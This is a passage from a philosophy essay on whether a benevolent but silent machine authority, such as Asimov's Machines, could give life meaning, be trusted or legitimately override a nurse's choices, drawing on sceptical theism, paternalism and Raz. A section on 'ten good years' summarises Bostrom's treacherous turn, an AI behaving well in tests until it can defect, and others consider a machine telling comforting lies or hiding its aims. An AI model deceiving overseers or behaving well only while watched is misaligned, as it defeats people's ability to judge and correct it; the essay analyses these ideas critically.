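How much this matters depends on what the authority does to achieve its purpose. If the father never mentioned his hopes and let his daughter live as she liked, he would not have wronged her. But the authority refused the nurse's transfer. If it did so because it has a role for her in the town, it is using her for an end that she has had no chance to accept or reject. Although it has not lied to her or threatened her, the refusal bypasses her judgement, which is largely what makes manipulation disrespectful.

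The authority could ask a person to take on a role without explaining the aim behind it. An officer may ask for a volunteer to hold a bridge until morning without saying what the campaign is meant to achieve. The volunteer can still agree, because she knows what her role is. The authority could likewise ask the nurse to stay on her ward for three years without revealing its governing aim. Even if that aim were beyond human understanding, she would still understand the request. So Metz's reply requires an authority to disclose the role it wants a person to play, but perhaps not the aim that role serves.

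Even if she agreed, she might still be serving something she would hate. The volunteer might be holding the bridge for an army on its way to burn a village. Metz does not have to worry about this, because his God is perfectly good. The nurse would have to trust that the aim is good, and whether she could have grounds for that trust is a separate question.

### Fulfilling an unknown purpose

Baier also objected that purpose theory does not tell us what our purpose is, and so gives us no practical guidance. Metz compares it with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Philosophers take utilitarianism seriously even though it is extremely hard to know which act that is. Metz argues that purpose theory could likewise be acceptable even if we did not know how to fulfil God's purpose.

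This is a good defence of the theory's truth. A person may be unable to identify what makes her life meaningful, just as she may never think of the best thing she could do. If purpose theory were true, and also applied to the authority's purposes, the nurse could fulfil her purpose by accident.

It is a weaker defence of the theory as something to live by. A utilitarian cannot trace every effect of a vaccination campaign, but she knows that fewer sick children count in its favour, and she can improve her estimates. Someone who does not know her purpose cannot tell which effects count in favour of an action. The authority might want the nurse to train her successors, or it might want her ward kept unchanged for comparison with another. She should take on students in the first case but not in the second, and nothing she learns about nursing will help her decide.

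Believers are seldom this badly off. Metz thinks we can give an intelligent answer to why God would create us. Many religions also tell their followers what to do, so a believer who cannot explain God's plan may still know her part in it.

Purpose theorists also disagree about how a person should fulfil her purpose. Her life might have more meaning if she takes pleasure in attaining God's goal, or if she pursues it because it is God's. The nurse enjoys her work, but she does not know what purpose it serves, so she cannot enjoy it as a success for the authority's plan or do it for the plan's sake. An unknown purpose can give her life as much meaning as a known one only if fulfilling it is all that matters.

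That version has a strange consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics in the debate about God have suggested that if pleasing God would greatly increase the meaning of our lives, displeasing him would presumably reduce it about as much. Suppose the same is true of the authority, and that it wanted the ward left unchanged for its comparison. Then she would have made her life less meaningful by training ten good nurses. It is much more plausible that the training made her life more meaningful and the authority's purpose made no difference.

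### Humans raised for food

Thomas Nagel, in "The Absurd" (1971), imagines us learning that other creatures are raising us for food. He argues that this purpose would not make our lives meaningful, for two reasons. We would not know whether the creatures' own lives had any significance. And even if we could see how our role made our lives meaningful to them, it is not clear how that role would make our lives meaningful to us.

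In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick considers a similar role, feeding intergalactic travellers. He stipulates that the travellers are important, which removes Nagel's doubt about the creatures, but few of us would find the role more satisfying. In Repp's version, for the Blog of the APA, our cosmic purpose is to be food for a more rational species that will succeed us. He thinks this would matter little, and that we could still ask why we should adopt any purpose the universe might have for us.

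A benevolent authority would not raise people for food, but it might well give them trivial roles. Nozick also imagines a case in which our part in God's plan is to fix a mildly annoying leaky tap. Such a role need not hurt anyone. The nurse could be healthy and fond of her work even if the authority's only purpose for her was to keep staffing on her ward steady so that it could test a forecast. It is hard to believe that the forecast's success would make her life more meaningful.

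Metz (2007) reports in *New Developments in the Meaning of Life* that critics of purpose theory use cases like these to argue that God's purpose could give us meaning only if it were exalted and not degrading. This condition, they argue, suggests a standard of meaning that does not depend on God's purpose. If we can tell that feeding the travellers is not good enough, we must be judging it by something other than who assigned it. A purpose theorist can reply that God would never assign us such a role. John Cottingham, whom Metz considers the theory's best recent defender, holds that God's nature is goodness itself and constrains what God wills. Nobody can say that a machine's nature is goodness itself, so the purposes it assigns need to meet the independent standard.

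### Sharing in a purpose

Nagel admits that serving God is usually supposed to be different, because believers hope to share in God's glory, whereas chickens do not share in the glory of coq au vin. He says that people who serve a state or a revolution can also come to feel that the larger cause is part of them. This suggests that fulfilling an assigned purpose adds meaning to a person's life only if she can share in it or endorse it as her own.

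Nozick held that a worthwhile role would draw on things about ourselves that we prize. Existing to feed space travellers, one of his examples, seems empty because the travellers need our flesh and have no use for anything we think or decide. Nursing could meet Nozick's requirement, but being employed only to keep staff numbers steady would not. The purpose must also deserve our endorsement, much as Wolf requires that what people love be worthy of love. Otherwise the creatures in Nagel's story, who raise humans for food, could make that purpose worthwhile by breeding humans who looked forward to the slaughterhouse.

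A harder problem is whether the person must actually endorse the purpose, or if it is enough that she would endorse it if she knew about it. Suppose a courier carries a sealed box across a border in wartime and dies without learning that it contained the vaccine that ended an epidemic. Wolf would presumably say that delivering it added no meaning to her life, as she says of the vultures that Sisyphus unknowingly scares away. Unlike the courier, Van Gogh knew what he was trying to do, though he did not live to see it succeed. So his posthumous fame, which may seem to show that people can gain meaning from things they never learn about, is not a close parallel to her case.

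It seems right to give the courier some credit for the vaccine, and also to think she would have gained more meaning by knowing what she carried. These views are compatible because meaning comes in degrees. The same would apply to the nurse if the authority had a purpose for her that she would gladly share. If it didn't tell her, she would lose much of the meaning she could get from serving that purpose, but not all of it. If her role was only to keep the staff count steady, she would lose very little meaning by never learning of it.

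The purpose may also belong to a group. Calvin's Machines serve humanity, and the authority might have a role in mind for the species but none for any particular nurse. In the Blog of the APA, Repp notices the same gap in Goff's account and says that each of us would have to identify with humanity before its role could matter to us personally. He suggests that we may already do so, citing Christine Korsgaard's claim in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that people see their lives as contributions to a larger community and judge how meaningful those lives are by what they contribute. The nurse might be glad to contribute to humanity's future, but it would help to know what kind of future the authority was planning.

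### An authority that assigns no role

The authority may have no purpose for anyone and only want people to be well. Baier's objection then does not apply, because assigning a person no purpose does not insult her. Nagel's and Nozick's cases do not apply either, because she has no trivial or degrading role to discover. The same is true of the charges of coercion and exploitation, insofar as they concern threats and rewards for serving a purpose.

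If the authority has no role for the nurse, she cannot gain meaning by fulfilling one. This would make her life empty only if meaning had no other source, and the lives of Einstein and Mandela seem meaningful even if God assigned them no purpose. She could still find meaning in her patients and her friends.

She may still object to particular decisions. Even if the authority has no purpose for her life, it could keep her in the town for the sake of patients there, and it would then be using her for an end she had not agreed to. Whether or not she has a role, she can also object that the authority decides where she works. Some philosophers argue that the mere existence of a superior being would make our lives less meaningful, and that objection doesn't depend on her having a role either.

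As long as the authority says nothing, however, she cannot tell whether it has no role for her or is hiding one. It could clear this up by telling people that it has no plans for them beyond their own welfare. It could do this without giving its reasons for refusing her transfer or explaining an aim that nobody could understand.

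## Whether people could trust a benevolence that gives no reasons

Telling people that the authority has no plans for them beyond their own welfare would help only if they believed it. The nurse's case assumes that the authority is benevolent, so she has not yet had to wonder about this. People who actually lived under such a system would have to judge whether it was benevolent from what it did and what it told them, without knowing its reasons.

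Philosophers of religion have studied this problem more fully than anyone else. Believers trust a God who permits terrible suffering and seldom says why, and critics ask whether that trust is reasonable.

### Sceptical theism

In a 1979 paper, William Rowe imagined a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for five days before it dies. *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil* (Rowe 2006) restates the argument he built on this case. An evil is pointless if God could have prevented it without losing an outweighing good or having to allow something equally bad or worse. If God exists, no evil is pointless. But the fawn's suffering probably is, because nobody can think of a good that required it, or that required five days of it instead of four. So God probably does not exist.

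Sceptical theism is the view that our failure to see a good reason for an evil is weak evidence that there is none. Its modern form goes back to Stephen Wykstra's *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* (1984). As Rowe reports his example, someone who looks into a garage and sees no dog can conclude that there is none, but can't conclude from seeing no fleas that there are no fleas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives a simple version of Wykstra's principle, that a person can reasonably believe something on certain evidence only if she can reasonably think the evidence would probably have been different had the belief been false. A doctor who drops a needle, looks it over and declares it free of bacteria fails this test, since the needle would look the same with bacteria on it.

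Michael Bergmann reaches a similar conclusion from claims that an atheist can accept. He argues that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are. We may also fail to see how an event serves a good we do know of, just as a chess novice knows that a grandmaster wants to win but cannot see how a particular move helps.

The same reasoning helps the authority. The nurse cannot think of a good reason for refusing her transfer, but she has seen only one ward's rota, while the authority has the records of every hospital in the country. Even if it had an excellent reason, she would probably not see it. The authority also needs less of an excuse than an almighty God, who could have put out the fire and kept any good that did not strictly depend on it. With forty nurses and fifty vacancies, the authority has to disappoint somebody.

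But this only removes a reason for distrust. Rowe allowed that a theist with strong independent grounds for belief, such as a religious experience, could reasonably infer that the fawn's suffering served some unknown good. The nurse would likewise need independent grounds for thinking the authority benevolent before she could infer that it had a good reason. Without them, the reason she doesn't know could just as easily be a bad one.

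How often the authority stays silent may not matter much. Some sceptical theists make a similar point about God, in reply to the argument that each unexplained case counts slightly against him, so that a thousand count heavily. They say the first few cases may rule out a God who always explains himself, but further cases are what one would expect from a God whose reasons usually lie beyond us. Likewise, after a few refusals, the nurse knows that the authority does not explain itself, and she learns little more from the next one.

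### The child in hospital

Wykstra suggests that God's wisdom might be to ours as an adult's is to a one-month-old baby's. The baby cannot discern most of its parents' reasons for letting it suffer pain. Wiser parents can also plan further ahead, so more of the goods they aim at will lie in a future the child cannot yet see. *The parent analogy* (2017) objects that the amount of inscrutable evil people meet is not what this comparison would lead us to expect.

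Rowe thinks the comparison counts against theism for a different reason. Loving parents may have to leave a sick child in hospital, among strangers who make him swallow foul medicine, and he may be too young to understand why. But they comfort him in any way they can and keep assuring him of their love, rather than taking the opportunity to go on holiday. Unlike the parents, Rowe writes, "God has been on holiday for centuries". Many people, including victims of the Holocaust, have suffered horribly without any sense that God was near them.

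In *The parent-child analogy and the limits of skeptical theism*, Erik Wielenberg (2015) argues against Christian theism on the grounds that some people undergo suffering that seems pointless to them and feel that God has abandoned them or never existed. A discussion of it for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, describes a four-year-old whose leg surgeons must amputate. Her parents would stay with her and explain the operation in whatever terms she could grasp. So even if a child can't understand the full reason, a loving parent gives her part of it.

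Sceptical theists reply that God's silence may serve some good that we cannot see. They argue that if we cannot judge God's reasons for permitting suffering, we cannot judge his reasons for leaving the sufferer alone either. The reply is consistent, but it makes it hard to say what treatment, if any, would count as evidence that God does not love us.

The parents in Rowe's example can comfort a child without explaining anything, and the authority could do the same for people. Even if no human could understand its aim, it could write to the nurse that it had read her application, knew the refusal was a blow and would look at her case again next year. Calvin excuses the Machines on the grounds that knowing the truth would make people unhappy, but this does not justify failing to send such a letter, because the letter need not contain any reasons. Sending it would take almost no effort, so an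 authority that never did would give people some reason to doubt its benevolence.

Sending the letter, however, would prove little. The parents' visits are convincing partly because the parents give up wages and sleep to visit. A machine can write a million letters of sympathy without a comparable sacrifice. A self-interested manager would also send them if nurses who felt appreciated worked harder.

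### Job

The Book of Job, in the Hebrew Bible, is the classic story of a sufferer whom God answers without giving a reason. Job is rich and blameless. Satan, who in the prologue is a member of God's court, suggests that Job is devout only because God rewards him, and God lets Satan test him. Job loses his herds, his ten children and his health. Three friends tell him that he must have sinned. He insists that he has not, and demands that God explain what has happened.

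God eventually answers Job out of a whirlwind. He asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and whether Job can command the morning or catch the sea monster Leviathan. Job withdraws his complaint, saying that he had only heard of God before and has now seen him. Job's friends had defended God, but God rebukes them and says that Job has spoken rightly. God gives Job twice his former wealth and ten more children but never tells him about the test.

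Much of God's speech to Job could come from a sceptical theist, since its point is that Job knows too little to judge. The speech is weak evidence of benevolence, because it shows Job only how much God knows and can do, and a cruel God could have made the same speech. If the authority answered the nurse's complaint by describing how it staffs four hundred hospitals, she would learn that it was competent but still not know what it wanted.

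Job could have understood the actual reason for his suffering. Readers of the prologue follow it easily, and some think it a poor one. So if an authority tells people that they could not possibly understand its reasons, they should not assume that those reasons are especially deep. God's silence during the test is partly defensible, because Job could not have shown that he was devout without reward if he had known he was being tested on it. Some good reasons work only while they are secret, but that would not justify keeping the secret after the test was over.

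Job gets a meeting with God instead of a reason, and it seems to satisfy him. This supports Rowe's idea that presence can comfort people when explanation is impossible. An automated authority may not have anything comparable to offer, since the nurse's meeting with it might only be another message.

### Kind lies

Suppose the authority assures the nurse that it had a good reason and wishes her well. Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, argues that sceptical theists could not rely on such an assurance even from God. Their own reasoning implies that God may have a good reason to lie to us even if we can't see one. A perfectly good being might lie if enough good depended on it. So for all we know, anything God tells us may be a justified lie.

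Sceptical theists must therefore either accept that nobody knows anything solely because God has said it, or give up their answer to Rowe. The first option creates a problem for any religion that bases a belief, such as belief in an afterlife, on revelation alone.

People are familiar with lies told out of love. Wielenberg cites Roberto Benigni's film *Life Is Beautiful* (1997), in which a father in a concentration camp persuades his small son that they are playing a game. He also cites the passage in Genesis where God tells Abraham to sacrifice Isaac and then stops him, though interpreters disagree about how to read it.

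This argument is harder to answer when the authority is a machine. Descartes answered a similar worry by declaring it contradictory for God to intend to deceive, which Wielenberg finds disappointing because it is a bare assertion. There is no contradiction in a machine that deceives. Calvin thinks the Machines stay silent out of kindness, and the same motive could easily lead them to tell a comforting falsehood. A benevolent authority with a plan for the nurse might tell her it had no plan because the truth would distress her, and a self-interested one might tell her the same thing to keep her at work. She could expect this assurance from either, so it should hardly change her mind. The more readily she excuses the authority's decisions by supposing that it has hidden reasons, the less she can rely on its word.

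McBrayer and Swenson replied to Wielenberg that, other things being equal, God would tell us only the truth (reported in The Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response*, 2013). They say sceptical theism rules out only judgements about what God would do all things considered. Their reply supports a presumption of honesty, since a good being needs a special reason to lie and none to tell the truth. But the nurse wants to know whether to believe one particular assurance, and for that she would need to know that other things are equal, and so that the authority has no special reason to mislead her.

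Segal argues in *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the sceptical theists' argument he models it on, so they can reject it without giving up their own. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* defends Wielenberg against both replies and adds two new arguments for his conclusion.

Other sceptical theists deny that people must rule out deception before they can know anything. Perception may justify our beliefs about the world unless we have evidence that it is misleading us. This reply works well for what the nurse can see for herself. She can know that her patients are recovering without first ruling out that the authority has filled her ward with actors. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, of the religious case, that the reply is less plausible for things we can learn only from the one who might be deceiving us.

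People cannot check the authority's aim unless somebody can inspect the system. A machine has an advantage over God here, at least in principle, because engineers could examine how it works and auditors could compare what it tells people with its records. In Asimov's story no human can check the Machines, and even where a check was possible, most people would have to trust the engineers. Whether those who hold power owe people reasons is a separate question, but someone would have to check any reasons the authority gave, because an authority that might lie for people's good could also give them false reasons.

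### Ten good years

If the nurse cannot rely on what the authority tells her, she can still look at how it has treated people. John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) discusses a reason to doubt such evidence, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Some critics of Bostrom proposed keeping an advanced AI in a closed test environment until it had behaved well in many trials. Bostrom objects that an AI with harmful aims would also behave well until it was too strong for human opposition to matter, a possibility he calls the treacherous turn. He therefore does not infer that an AI is benign just because it seems so. Danaher compares this reasoning to that of sceptical theists, who do not infer that an evil is pointless just because it seems pointless.

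Danaher sets out two opposite conclusions. The first is that Bostrom's doubt is absurd. Hume pointed out that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet we rightly expect it to. If we refused to learn from good behaviour, we would also have to suspect ordinary systems that have worked well for years. The second is that Bostrom is right and should be more alarmed, in which case we should stop AI research altogether. Danaher sees some reason to favour the second conclusion. God supposedly made everything we experience, so all of it is evidence about his intentions, but we would see an AI only in a few contrived situations. An AI, unlike the sun, could also have something to gain from our expectations.

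Suppose the nurse is at first 70 per cent confident that the authority is benevolent. She thinks the alternative is a self-interested manager that looks after people because healthy people are useful to it. She then has ten good years. If the manager would have treated her just as well, those years are not evidence either way, and her confidence should stay at 70 per cent, even after a hundred such years.

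Now suppose that the manager would be slightly more likely to neglect her. Each year has a 0.99 chance of being good if the authority is benevolent and a 0.9 chance if it is self-interested, and how one year goes does not affect the next. The chance of ten good years in a row is then about 0.904 under benevolence (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times) and about 0.349 under self-interest. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her confidence should rise to

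(0.7 × 0.904) / (0.7 × 0.904 + 0.3 × 0.349) ≈ 0.86.

A neighbour who started at 0.3 would reach only about 0.53 after the same ten years. The two could reasonably disagree about the authority even though it had treated them equally well.

These figures also help with a difficulty for Wykstra's principle. Suppose a day care centre reports that a child has slept at nap time every day for three months. It is reasonable to infer that she is asleep at nap time today, but the reports would be the same if today were an exception. Read strictly, the principle rules out this inference and almost any other from a track record. Wykstra and Timothy Perrine therefore restate it to require that the evidence be less than 50 per cent likely if the belief is false. The nurse's ten good years have a probability of 0.349 if the manager is sometimes neglectful, which meets this condition, but 0.904 if he would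 have treated her just as well, which does not.

A single bad year would matter far more than a good one. It is ten times as likely under self-interest as under benevolence, so it would lower her confidence from 0.86 to about 0.38, and she would need about 24 more good years to make up for it. She could excuse the bad year on the ground that a benevolent authority could have had reasons she cannot see. If that makes bad years as likely under benevolence as under self-interest, good years must also be equally likely under both, since every year is either good or bad. Her ten good years would then no longer count in the authority's favour.

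Bostrom's deceiver would be more careful than the manager and would make every year good until it was ready to turn against people. If this deceiver were the only alternative to a benevolent authority, ten good years would slightly lower her confidence, to about 0.68, because even a benevolent authority has an occasional bad year.

A good record can show that an authority is competent and make careless exploitation unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a benevolent authority from one that would have behaved the same way for other reasons. More years under the same circumstances would not help, but different circumstances might. Even a self-interested authority has reason to treat a working nurse well if it wants the hospitals to run. She would learn more from how it treats retired nurses, or patients who will never work again and whose care is expensive, because a self-interested authority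 has little reason to spend money on them unless it is trying to impress everyone else.

### Trusting too much

Complete trust would bring its own problem. Danaher describes a person who finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Critics of sceptical theism argue that a believer who thinks such suffering may serve a hidden good has no way to decide whether to call an ambulance. The nurse could face a similar problem if the authority lowered a patient's dose of pain relief without saying why, and he was plainly in pain. If she were certain that it had a good reason, she would leave him as he was. If she did this often enough, she would stop using the judgement that makes the nursing hers.

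Some theists answer that God has commanded them to help others. But they must then trust the command, which brings back Wielenberg's problem. Another answer uses a distinction from Wykstra. A parent may let a child neglect her homework so that she can learn responsibility. The good comes from leaving the choice to her, not from the bad mark, so doing the homework doesn't undermine it. An authority might similarly leave gaps in patients' care for nurses to fill. But if it ordered the lower dose itself, it was hardly leaving the choice to the nurse.

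Sceptical theists also point out that nobody knows all the consequences of anything they do. People usually help anyway, and they have no reason to suppose that the unseen consequences favour doing nothing. The nurse would have such a reason if she believed that a benevolent and well-informed authority had chosen the dose. She would do better to trust the authority as she trusts a good consultant, whose instructions she normally follows but would question if a patient was in obvious distress. However, she can ring a consultant and ask for an explanation, which the authority would not give.

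### Knowledge, trust and hope

The nurse helps her patients whether the authority is benevolent or self-interested, so most of the meaning in her life would remain even if she doubted the authority. A Stoic might advise her to accept her posting whatever the reason for it, which would require no trust. Trust matters if she sees her posting as part of a good plan and works partly for the sake of that plan.

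Even then the nurse does not need to know that the plan is good. A scientist can spend twenty years on a vaccine without knowing whether it will work, and her devotion is no less meaningful. On Wolf's view, what a person loves must really be worthy of love, but she need not be certain that it is. The nurse can care about a plan that she only hopes exists. She may gain some meaning from serving it if it exists and is good, but she gains none from that source if the authority is only a self-interested manager, however sure of the plan she was.

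Trust can also survive a good deal of doubt. In the King James Version, Job says of God, "Though he slay me, yet will I trust in him". The New Revised Standard Version follows a different reading of the Hebrew and has him say, "I have no hope". In both versions he then says he will defend himself to God's face, and he keeps addressing God to the end. Rowe quotes St Anselm, who complained in the eleventh century that he was made to see God but had never seen him. Anselm went on believing, which Rowe suggests was easier in an age of faith, before science had offered other explanations of human life. The nurse has another explanation from the start, since a self-interested manager might also have given her ten good years.

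How much evidence she needs depends on what she risks. To hope that the plan is good, she only has to want it to be good and think that it could be. That hope can keep her going in work she would have reason to do anyway. But if the authority asked her to leave her friends and her dying father for a post whose purpose it would not disclose, hope would be a poor reason to go. She would need justified trust, and ten good years on her own ward might not justify it.

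## Paternalism and running one's own life

The nurse might have every reason to trust the authority and still say that where she lives and works is her own business, and that the authority should have let her decide even if she would have decided badly. This is the usual objection to paternalism. Unlike Baier's objection to assigned purposes, it applies even to an authority that has no purpose for her to serve and only wants to do her good.

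### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act or omission as paternalistic if it meets three conditions: it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the party responsible does it only because they believe it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values.

The refusal meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on the authority's reason, which the nurse doesn't know. If the authority refused because it thought she would be lonely in the other city, it acted paternalistically. If it refused because patients needed her where she was, it didn't, although the refusal restricts her just as much. So she can't tell whether the authority treated her like a child or weighed her claim against other people's.

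The authority's silence may be paternalistic even when its decision is not. It might refuse the transfer for the patients' sake, then keep the reason from the nurse for the nurse's own good. Dworkin counts lies, threats and withholding information a person has a right to as clear cases of interference. Calvin thinks the Machines keep quiet to spare people unhappiness. If people have a right to know how the Machines govern them, that silence is paternalistic, like that of a doctor who hides a diagnosis.

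Dworkin also distinguishes soft from hard paternalism, using Mill's example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back, but only to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Soft paternalism therefore requires somebody to tell the man about the bridge. An authority that expected the other hospital to close could delay the nurse's transfer, tell her why, and leave the choice to her. If it stops her for her own good and never tells her why, it is a hard paternalist.

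Paternalists also differ in what they correct. Weak paternalists interfere only when people choose bad means to their own ends, for example by making someone who cares more about safety than convenience wear a seat belt. Strong paternalists also override ends they consider mistaken. If an authority hides its aim, people can't tell which kind of paternalism it is practicing. The nurse can't tell whether the authority thinks she misjudged how to get what she wanted or thinks she wanted the wrong thing.

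### The judgement behind it

Seana Shiffrin (2000) and Jonathan Quong (2011) argue that paternalism is wrong because of what the paternalist thinks of the other person. On Shiffrin's account, the paternalist substitutes his judgement for the other person's in a matter that is properly hers to control, because he thinks his is better. He may do this for reasons other than her good. If the nurse had founded a charity and the authority took over its accounts to help more people, that would be paternalism on Shiffrin's definition but not on Dworkin's. On Quong's account, someone acts paternalistically when he tries to benefit another person because he doubts that she would manage the matter well herself, even with the relevant information. He need not interfere with her liberty. Both think that paternalism demeans the other person, and Quong says that it denies her standing as a free and equal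 citizen who can make and pursue her own plans.

A machine's judgement would not obviously be demeaning, partly because it may be true. Few drivers feel insulted that a navigation system has better information about the roads than they do, but the system only suggests a route, and the driver still steers. Similarly, a surgeon knows far more than her patient about an operation but still needs his consent. Superior knowledge is a reason for people to listen to the authority, but it does not by itself show that the authority should also decide.

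The authority's silence makes the insult harder to excuse. If it had learned only at the last minute that the other hospital was closing, it could have stopped the nurse without implying anything about her competence. But it has had three years to tell her. By keeping both the information and the decision to itself, it implies that she would choose badly even if she knew what it knows. Its silence would be less insulting if its aim were beyond human understanding, because then no human could use an explanation to make a better choice.

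As with Baier's objection, however, an insult need not make a life less meaningful. Critics who think paternalism takes away meaning have to show that deciding for oneself is part of what gives a life its value.

### Kant, Mill and Tocqueville

In his 1793 essay known as "Theory and Practice", Kant attacked governments that care for people as a father cares for his children. Their subjects, like minors who can't tell what is good for them, must rely on the ruler to judge how they should be happy, and on his kindness to want them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". He thought each person may seek happiness as he thinks best, as long as he leaves others the same freedom, and that nobody may force him to be happy in someone else's way.

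The charge of paternalism fits an authority that governs people for their own good, even if it is benevolent. It doesn't apply when the authority refuses the nurse something to protect her patients. As Dworkin describes the Kantian view, a paternalist uses people merely as means to their own good. The person benefits, but she has not adopted that good as her own end. Kant is writing about what a government may rightfully do, though, not about what makes a life meaningful.

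Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) comes closer to the question of meaning. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill. The utilitarian one is that an ordinary adult usually knows and cares more about her own interests than any official does, so interference tends to do harm. Dworkin points out that such arguments can establish only a presumption against interfering. An authority with the records of every hospital in the country might often rebut that presumption.

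Mill's other argument rests on the value of free choice. He says that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. He also thinks that perception, judgement and moral preference are like muscles, which people develop only by using them. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life, he says, needs only an ape's power of imitation. Others might guide such a person along a good path and keep him out of harm's way, but Mill asks what he would then be worth as a human being. Mill imagines automatons that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace real men and women with them.

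The nurse uses her judgement every day on the ward, so Mill's worry applies to only part of her life, though she may get no practice in deciding what kind of life to lead. His comparison of judgement with muscles also rests on an empirical claim, and someone could maintain her judgement through her work while a machine chose her city. The comparison is more convincing if the machine makes nearly all her decisions.

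Alexis de Tocqueville described something like this in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He feared that citizens absorbed in their private pleasures would come under an "immense and tutelary power" that saw to their safety and managed their main concerns. It would resemble a parent's power, except that it would try to keep them children forever instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would cover society with small, complicated rules and bend people's wills without breaking them, seldom forcing anyone to act.

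Tocqueville's comparison suggests judging a benevolent authority by whether it hands over decisions as people learn to make them, as parents do with their children. If the authority refused a new nurse's first choice of posting but let her choose after five years, it would be closer to a parent than to the power Tocqueville described. It could do this without ever explaining the refusal, although an explanation would help her learn to choose well sooner.

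### The man in the pit and the hounded woman

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of autonomy, in which an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

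Raz uses two invented cases to show what an adequate range of options is. A man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life, with enough food to keep him from suffering. His only choices are trivial ones, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. A woman lives on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Almost every choice she makes could kill her, and staying alive takes so much strength and ingenuity that she cannot think about anything else. Neither is autonomous, because an autonomous life needs both large and small decisions, and some variety among them.

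A benevolent authority would rescue the hounded woman, but it risks putting everyone in a comfortable pit by taking over all the large decisions. The nurse is not in that pit yet, because the authority has closed off only one city and she can still decide whom to befriend, whether to marry and how to treat her patients.

Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that we should ask whether a person's options are optimal, not merely adequate, though he sees no plausible case for providing everyone with either. Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good, so an authority that removed only immoral options would take nothing of value. Wall, however, thinks that some people need access to such options if their range is to be adequate, and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* also calls Raz's claims on this point too strong. If the authority makes theft impossible for a cashier who has never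 stolen from the till, the money is safer, but her honesty no longer shows in what she does. An authority that thoroughly protected people from temptation would leave them fewer chances to lead decent lives by their own choice.

Independence means freedom from coercion and manipulation, and it concerns how other people treat a person as well as what she can do. If a landslide had blocked the only road to the other city, the nurse would have had the same options as she had after the refusal, but nobody would have overruled her. This partly answers Calvin, who says humanity was always at the mercy of climate and economic forces. Those forces limited people's options, but the climate has no will to impose on anyone.

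### When a directive binds

Raz did not conclude that autonomous people should reject authority. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, returned to a theory he called the service conception, which explains how someone could be justified in subjecting her will to another's. An authority is legitimate when it serves the reasons that its subjects already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

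- The person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she tried to follow the authority's directives than if she did not (the normal justification thesis).
- The matter is one where it is better to act on those reasons than to decide for oneself (the independence condition).
- The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons (the dependence thesis).

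A directive that meets these conditions gives the person a reason to comply and also a reason not to act on some of the considerations against complying, because the authority has already weighed them. The reasons the authority weighs need not concern her own interests. The nurse has reason to help patients, so a posting that served them better than her own choice could bind her even if it made her less happy.

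The normal justification thesis must be applied separately to each person and each matter. The authority probably knows better than any nurse how many staff each hospital needs, but a particular nurse may be a better judge of whether she could build up a hospice in her home city. The authority could then have a claim to her obedience about staffing in general but not about the hospice.

The independence condition limits authority even where the authority's judgement is better than the person's own. Suppose the authority could pick a husband who would make the nurse slightly happier than the man she would choose. She would still have reason to choose for herself, because such choices are partly how people decide what will matter in their lives. Choosing a safe dose of a drug is different, since hardly anything of value depends on her working it out by herself. Her posting lies in between,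 because it shapes her life, but forty nurses cannot all decide for themselves who will fill the least popular vacancies. Raz's theory provides no exact way to measure such cases.

This condition also bears on recent arguments about AI. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence that acts in humanity's best interests and places all people under a conservatorship, an arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot. He assumes that once machines choose better than people, it will be illogical for people to decide for themselves and get worse results. On Raz's view, this is true only where getting the best result matters more than deciding for oneself. A person can rationally choose their own career or husband even if a machine would choose better.

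On Raz's theory, the mildest form of silence, not stating reasons for each directive, is compatible with legitimate authority. *Authorities that Perform a "Partial Service"* (Leiter Reports, 2007) quotes him as saying that people must be able to identify a directive as the authority's without relying on the reasons it is meant to settle. If the nurse had to work out whether she should move before she could tell what the authority had decided, the decision would be no use to her.

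But Raz also says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. They can rely on its directives only if they have trustworthy beliefs about who has authority. Otherwise they obey the right body only by luck. Kirby doubts that Raz can hold this consistently. If subjects must reliably believe that the authority meets the three conditions, they can obey it and still rely on their own judgement, as Raz claims. But Raz also wrote about governments that promote a good life among citizens who have false beliefs about the good, and some of what he wrote makes sense only without that requirement.

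If Raz keeps the requirement, the nurse's ten good years do not meet it, because they don't show that she did better than she would have done by choosing for herself. The authority could supply better evidence without explaining any of its decisions, for example by letting a random tenth of nurses choose their own postings and publishing how both groups fared. The results would help show whether the authority satisfies the normal justification thesis. The dependence thesis is harder to check, because it concerns what the authority bases its decisions on, and a self-interested manager might get equally good results. People who don't know the authority's governing aim will find it hard to tell whether it weighs their reasons at all.

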